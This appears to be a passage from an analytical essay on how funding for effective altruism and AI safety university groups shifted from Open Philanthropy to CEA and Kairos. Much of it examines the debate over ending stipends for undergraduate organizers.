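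But the later steps are hard to reconcile with the idea that Open Philanthropy gave up student groups to save money. When Kairos took over the AI safety groups, it promised to keep a similar bar and funding levels. In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years, according to Kairos (2026). That money also pays for much larger programs than student groups, so it can't be compared directly with what the fellowship paid out, but it still suggests that the funder wasn't short of money.

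The timing also fits the administrative explanation better. Zabel was worried about staff capacity before FTX failed, Open Philanthropy kept the fellowship going for more than two years afterward, and it handed over each set of groups once another organization was ready to take them. A small-grants program that needs frequent contact with students doesn't suit a foundation whose staff mostly evaluate organizations.

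All these reasons come from the funder, which might not have wanted to publicize any wish to distance itself from EA. But in the same announcement, Rose openly gave reputation as a reason for ending undergraduate stipends. If it had also been an important reason for the handover, she could easily have said so.

FTX therefore explains the pause and much of the higher bar, and perhaps part of the pay cut. It probably played a minor part in the handovers, which Open Philanthropy would have had good reason to make anyway.

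### What CEA offers EA groups

CEA now pays for EA groups' expenses but not for anyone's time. According to CEA's *Group Support Grants*, a small group gets $400–1,500 a year by default, a medium one $1,500–4,500 and a large one $4,500–9,000. CEA adjusts these amounts for the cost of living and sets no formal maximum, but the defaults are far below the $2,000–40,000 that Open Philanthropy commonly paid.

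The rules are also more detailed. CEA (2024) noted that Open Philanthropy's expense funding had been flexible, whereas CEA's guidelines set amounts for particular items. A group can spend up to $5 a person on event snacks and $20 a person on a meal, but normally has only one or two such meals a semester. A two-night retreat can cost up to $150 a person, and CEA sets a higher bar for approving one. Each group needs an organizer who has passed a 20–25 minute interview about EA and organizing. About three-quarters of active lead organizers pass. CEA had offered grants of this kind alongside Open Philanthropy's for years, so EA groups mostly lost the more generous of two sources.

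Early in the new arrangement, CEA paused grant payments in June and July 2025 and resumed them on August 11, as it reported in *Apply now group support grants are back* (2025).

Organizers can also join CEA's Organizer Support Program, which offers at least three meetings with an experienced mentor, plus workshops and help with planning. It reached 223 organizers in 50 countries in 2025, according to CEA's *Program Manager, Global Groups*. CEA's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*, the page for the fall 2026 round, gives a total of more than 600 organizers in 43 countries. The program can't have reached fewer countries in total than in one year, so at least one count must be out of date or use a different definition.

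CEA puts more effort into a few leading universities through its pilot program, and has revived several groups there. One was at Stanford, among the movement's most established campuses in early 2022, so the group there must have declined badly in between. CEA's published results compare the pilot groups with the groups in its broader support program:

| People reached by groups | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
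| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introductory events, broader program | about 1,000 | about 1,500 | +50% |
| Introductory course graduates, broader program | about 650 | about 700 | +8% |
| Highly engaged members, broader program | about 200 | about 275 | +38% |
| Introductory events, pilot program | 205 | 638 | +211% |
| Introductory course graduates, pilot program | 113 | 235 | +108% |
| Highly engaged members, pilot program | 36 | 84 | +133% |

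The counts come from CEA's *CEA is growing again*. The percentages are recalculated from those counts because several of the printed ones don't match. The pilot groups grew much faster, though from a low base. The totals don't show whether each group grew or CEA worked with more groups, or how much of the growth came from CEA's help rather than a general recovery in interest. In early 2026, CEA wrote that it was unclear whether groups were reaching their potential and that it had not yet perfected its support for volunteers.

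### What Kairos offers AI safety groups

Kairos combined Open Philanthropy's funding with its own mentoring program to create the Pathfinder Fellowship. At the launch in July 2025, Kairos offered each group an initial $500, then longer-term funding based on a budget the organizers drew up with a mentor. Experienced organizers could apply for money without the mentoring. Groups without their own legal entity got a payment card with a spending limit through another nonprofit, BERI, so students no longer had to receive the group's money in their personal bank accounts.

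The fall 2026 round had similar terms. Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026) said the application took about an hour and asked for written answers and two short recorded ones. Ogar's *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (2026) reported that groups could request money for anything from computing power to pizza, and that graduate students could request a stipend.

Pathfinder has grown quickly. In fall 2025 it had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos, and by 2026 it was supporting more than 100 organizers a semester, up from 15 in its early days. Kairos also reported that the number of AI safety groups had risen from a few dozen to nearly 100, and that it had distributed more than $1.4 million in grants to them. Some of that growth would surely have happened anyway, because AI was getting much more attention.

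Kairos was very small for most of this time. It had three employees in January 2026, so much of the active support that Open Philanthropy had wanted for organizers came from other organizers acting as mentors. By the time it announced the $50 million, Kairos had grown to 12 people and was hiring a team for student groups. It planned to pay regional organizers to look after several groups each, and to start more groups at top universities. Only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States have an AI safety group, according to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project that Kairos funds to find students willing to start one.

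In its one published result about careers, Kairos identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after going through its programs. An AI agent searched for past participants' current jobs, and staff checked each case. Kairos believes it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of these moves, partly because many of the people had dealt with no other AI safety program. But the figure includes people from SPAR, a research training program that now expects to accept more than 500 people a round, and Kairos gave no separate number for Pathfinder.

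Kairos also estimated that its most promising participants now start contributing within 5 to 9 months, down from an earlier estimate of 1 to 3 years. For Pathfinder, this group is roughly the top 30% of participants. Kairos chose these people because they looked promising, so the estimate is weak evidence of how quickly a typical organizer starts contributing.

One reader of the Kairos announcement worried that the organization was taking on too many new projects at once. Another asked how it would stop the people it trained from helping AI companies move faster. An organizer familiar with the programs replied that Kairos screens applicants for their motives, and that training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worthwhile because so few people work on safety. The questioner was not persuaded. If AI companies need some safety researchers to advance,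 training more of them could speed up the companies' progress, and this would look like a success if measured by the number of people placed in safety jobs.

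## The dispute over paying undergraduates

Before the fellowship had made many grants, Zabel expected complaints about pay. In her half of the announcement she wrote with Bergal, she said stipends could attract people who did not share the funder's goals and might also look like a frivolous use of money. She thought appearances deserved care, but she generally preferred explaining an unconventional decision to avoiding a good one "out of fear of social censure". She thought that approach had worked fairly well so far, especially with the people whose opinions mattered most to her team's goals. Just over two years later, Open Philanthropy stopped paying undergraduates, largely because of how the payments looked on campus.

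Both worries predated the fellowship. Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, reported having to answer objections to EA's spending more often than the standard objections to its ideas. People, including some committed members, asked whether flying students across the Atlantic or sending them to a rented house for a weekend was the best use of the money.

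Rosenfeld also worried that money could bias people's judgment. A first-year student who gets interested in EA soon learns that starting a longtermist group brings pay, flights and conferences, probably the best deal any student society can offer. That student might not look hard for flaws in longtermism. Rosenfeld had met several organizers who weren't convinced by longtermism but pursued it anyway because of the money. Even so, he thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile, and that paying people could open community building to students from poorer families.

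Some readers had seen frugality put people off too. One, evhub, had taken EA's early reluctance to spend money on student groups and salaries as a sign that its members didn't take their own ideals seriously. Ben West said that job candidates asked him why the pay wasn't far above market rates more often than they asked why it was so high. But West's candidates, unlike students choosing between clubs, were looking for a salary. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, still thought that the movement had lost a useful, hard-to-fake way of showing altruism when its members stopped living frugally, and that it now needed another.

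### A complaint from Columbia

Dave Banerjee led Columbia University's EA group for a year and then left the movement. He wrote in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (Banerjee, 2023) that he had received "an outrageous amount of money" for the job, and predicted that the campus newspaper would attack the group if it found out. He said the money had not made him take the role more seriously, and he doubted that it made other organizers work much harder, since most of them came from wealthy backgrounds. He wanted Open Philanthropy to pay only students who needed it. Otherwise, he wanted it to cut the rate to something like $15 an hour if its exit survey of organizers showed that the money helped somewhat, and to stop paying if the money had made little difference.

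Pay was a small part of Banerjee's post. He mainly complained that groups promise to help students work out for themselves which problems matter most, then steer them toward AI safety. He wrote that in the last week of an introductory course he had led, he asked five participants to name the most pressing problem. Two said AI safety, though neither had a background in AI, and he pushed them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses. He didn't follow up with the other three. He conceded that he probably overestimated how much course leaders influence people, and one reader pointed out that two out of five is poor evidence of groupthink.

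Several commenters on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* connected this culture to the stipends. One argued that students who expect more money for promoting AI safety may slowly come to believe in it, because promoting something they doubt is uncomfortable. Defenders of stipends can't easily dismiss this, because if money can change how much organizers do, it may also change what they think. Another commenter, who had restarted a university group, felt certain they could get money from CEA by falsely claiming to prioritize AI safety, but hadn't been willing to try.

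A former Columbia student who now donates to charity shared Zabel's concern about motives, arguing that the further a club's pay rises above the usual campus wage, the more it attracts people who want the money. Companies have the same problem, but they can measure performance and dismiss people, which student clubs are bad at. Someone who knew the Columbia group replied that nobody advertised these positions as jobs. Organizers applied to the funder individually and had to pass an interview, so a student who only wanted the money would first have had to get deeply involved in the club. That would deter most opportunists, but it would not stop pay from gradually influencing the beliefs of sincere organizers.

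### Open Philanthropy ends the stipends

On December 10, 2024, Rose announced that undergraduates who applied after December could no longer get stipends, whatever their group's subject. Those who applied earlier could still receive them, generally until the end of the academic year. Open Philanthropy continued to pay the expenses of non-EA groups and to fund non-students who organized such groups full time. The first version of the announcement also ended stipends for graduate students. Rose corrected this on January 21, 2025, calling it an oversight and explaining that paying graduate students is less unusual and that their time probably has more valuable alternative uses.

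Open Philanthropy had surveyed organizers it funded. According to Rose, stipends had on average "substantively" increased their motivation, hours and self-assessed effectiveness, though the effect "was not enormous". Some could not have organized at all without the money. But organizers also said that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves avoided mentioning the payments for fear of such a reaction. The organizers' own attitudes to the stipends were mixed.

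Rose published no figures, including the number of respondents or an estimate of the extra hours, and did not give the wording of the questions. The respondents also had a financial interest in the answer, which might have led them to exaggerate the benefits, so it is more striking that they reported the embarrassment.

Rose called the decision difficult and explained it with the idea of "weirdness points", which holds that people tolerate only so much strangeness from a person or group, so it is best to be strange only about what matters. Organizers already have to defend unfamiliar ideas about AI or charity, and Rose thought it would be nice if they did not also have to defend their pay, which few undergraduates get for running a club. Retreats and free food can look odd too, but Rose judged that their benefits justified them.

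This is close to the opposite of what Zabel had said in 2022. One difference is that a foundation can publish its reasoning and wait for people to be persuaded, whereas an undergraduate has to justify the money to a skeptical classmate in a minute or two, and that may be the classmate's first impression of the group.

### Whether appearances should count

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, thought Open Philanthropy had made a mistake. He argued that giving up cost-effective grants to look frugal wastes money, because the funder then has to spend more elsewhere to do the same amount of good. He also expected organizers to have a harder time explaining themselves. Instead of saying that stipends were cost-effective, as they could before, they would have to say that the club's own principles favored paying them but the funder had given way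 because people found it weird. He guessed that the decision would do more damage to the movement's reputation in the long run, because people respect consistency.

Zach Stein-Perlman called this circular. He argued that Open Philanthropy would have betrayed its principles only if it thought ending stipends did less good overall, and it evidently thought ending them did more good once it had counted the effects on reputation. It might have given appearances too much weight, but that would be an ordinary mistake. Habryka answered that the same reasoning could excuse misdescribing your principles whenever that made people act better. He thought appearances should count for something, but it bothered him that the students Open Philanthropy was afraid of alienating were the ones the club was supposed to teach about cost-effectiveness. He also saw a "hint of deception" in spending more to seem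 thrifty.

Stein-Perlman seems right about the logic. The charge of deception is also weak here, because Rose explained the reasons in public and admitted that the stipends had worked. And the awkward conversation Habryka imagined will probably be rare. Few other clubs pay their organizers, so few students will think to ask why this one doesn't. (One reader suggested that Habryka's comment made more sense in light of a wider conflict between Lightcone and Good Ventures, which seemed to have stopped funding it.)

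David T, another commenter, questioned Habryka's premise. Open Philanthropy had found that paid organizers did more, but David T argued that this didn't show that paying them was the best use of the money. An organizer's main job is to persuade other students to be more altruistic, so if the stipend makes the appeal less convincing, it undermines the work it pays for. Habryka agreed that he was only inferring that the stipends had been among Open Philanthropy's most cost-effective grants, reputation aside, and said he would change his mind if its staff told him otherwise.

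### How much work the money bought

Organizers gave different accounts of how pay affected them. One commenter on Banerjee's post said that organizing used to feel like a distraction from more important things. After being paid, they at least doubled their hours on the club and felt more responsible for it. McCurdy had worked several part-time jobs in college and said that a stipend let her spend that time on her group instead, though she turned it down in her last semester because she no longer needed it. Banerjee noticed no effect on himself.

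All sides could be right if stipends greatly improved the work of a few organizers and did little for the rest. The average effect would then be substantial but not enormous, and a funder would do better to find and pay those few than to pay everyone or no one.

The value of the extra hours is also uncertain. A commenter on *community builders spend too much time community building* estimated that 15 hours of organizing a week achieves somewhat more than three times as much as 5 hours, but thought that what students gain from other uses of the time usually outweighs what the extra organizing achieves.

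Open Philanthropy may already have been able to measure the effect of paying undergraduates. In the spring of 2025, some undergraduates still had stipends from earlier applications, while others had missed the deadline. Comparing the hours the two groups worked, and how many people completed their courses, would have given a rough answer, because students who apply early may be better organized to begin with. A lottery among qualified applicants would have avoided that problem.

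### How many students it put off

Open Philanthropy's evidence on this question was secondhand, because it asked organizers what other students thought. Organizers seldom get to interview the students whose views matter most here, those who heard about the pay and never came back.

Whether student clubs pay their organizers varies between campuses. A British commenter wrote that student unions fund clubs' activities but volunteers run the clubs, and that learning at a freshers' fair that organizers were paid would have made EA look much worse. A later reply noted that new graduates at leading British employers earned around £30,000 a year, less than the bottom of Open Philanthropy's full-time range for British undergraduates. A former student at Haverford College in Pennsylvania recalled only one paid "club" there, an environmental committee whose leaders got $9–10 an hour. By contrast, the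 organizer whose hours had doubled said that every serious club on campus paid students or hired interns, including environmental and Christian clubs.

How much this matters depends on how much extra work the stipend buys. Suppose an organizer would work 10 hours a week unpaid and 15 with a stipend, and the group gains members in proportion to those hours. The stipend then makes the group smaller if it puts off more than a third of the students who would otherwise have joined. That threshold falls to a sixth if pay adds only 2 hours and rises to a half if pay doubles the hours. The true thresholds are lower, since the funder could have spent the money on something else. "Mildly to moderately" negative opinions could put off more or fewer students than these thresholds.

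A group could test this at the start of the year by mentioning the stipends on a random half of its leaflets and counting the sign-ups from each half. The test would not measure the damage from a hostile article in the campus newspaper, which Banerjee feared.

### Who can afford to organize unpaid

Another commenter, Jason, objected to the decision as unfair. Running a group helps people get jobs in a very competitive field, so if the work is unpaid, students with family money have an advantage and the field loses good people who had to earn a living. He suggested paying only organizers in financial need, at no more than the usual student wage at their university. In the United States, a funder could check whether applicants received need-based financial aid or had given up a campus job to organize.

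Weronika, a group's only organizer, wrote in reply to CEA's post about the changes that a grant from Open Philanthropy was "the single most important thing" that had made it possible to set the group up. Weronika had expected to need a job to cover living costs, which would have left no time for the group. Weronika feared that without such grants, only well-off students would lead groups.

Another commenter guessed that few applicants were in that position and that most simply wanted some reward for working 8 to 20 hours a week. A third thought "difficult financial situation" was the wrong test, because ordinary students work. In a 2024 survey of 10,000 British students, 56% of full-time undergraduates had paid jobs, averaging 14.5 hours a week. Three-quarters of those with jobs said they worked to meet living costs, which implies that about 42% of full-time undergraduates were working to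 get by. A typical fellow spent at most about as long organizing as these students spent at their jobs, so many of the students would have had to choose between the two.

Banerjee's impression that most organizers were wealthy doesn't settle the matter either, since unpaid organizing in earlier years could be the reason they were. Open Philanthropy could find out by comparing how many organizers received financial aid before and after the stipends ended, and by asking former fellows why they quit.

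Rose justified continuing to pay graduate students by saying that their time has more valuable alternative uses, but the same reason applies to an undergraduate who would otherwise be working to pay rent. Need-based pay at ordinary student wages would have kept much of the benefit for the people who most needed it, and would have been easier to defend on campus. Banerjee and Jason proposed something like it, and David T wondered whether Open Philanthropy had considered it, but Rose's announcement didn't discuss it. Need-based pay does have practical problems. McCurdy had written in 2023 that need is hard to track, and CEA, which then offered some stipends of its own, had made organizers ask for the money instead of paying them by default.

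### Groups without paid undergraduates

Kairos kept Open Philanthropy's policy of not paying undergraduates when it took over the AI safety groups. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) offered stipends only to "select graduate student organizers", and Ogar's notice for the fall 2026 round still limited them to graduate students.

Groups did not collapse. The group programs of CEA and Kairos both grew, so undergraduate pay evidently isn't necessary for growth.

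But neither organization has separated groups that lost stipends from groups that never had them, and much else changed at the same time. Some stipends ran until the summer of 2025, CEA took on more groups, and interest in AI safety surged. Applications to Kairos's research program rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Totals could also rise despite the loss of organizers like Weronika, if keener or richer students elsewhere replaced them.

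CEA said in December 2024 that it would study whether to pay part-time organizers, and hoped to publish more by the following summer. It does not appear to have done so. For now, CEA refers organizers who want pay to a list of other funders.
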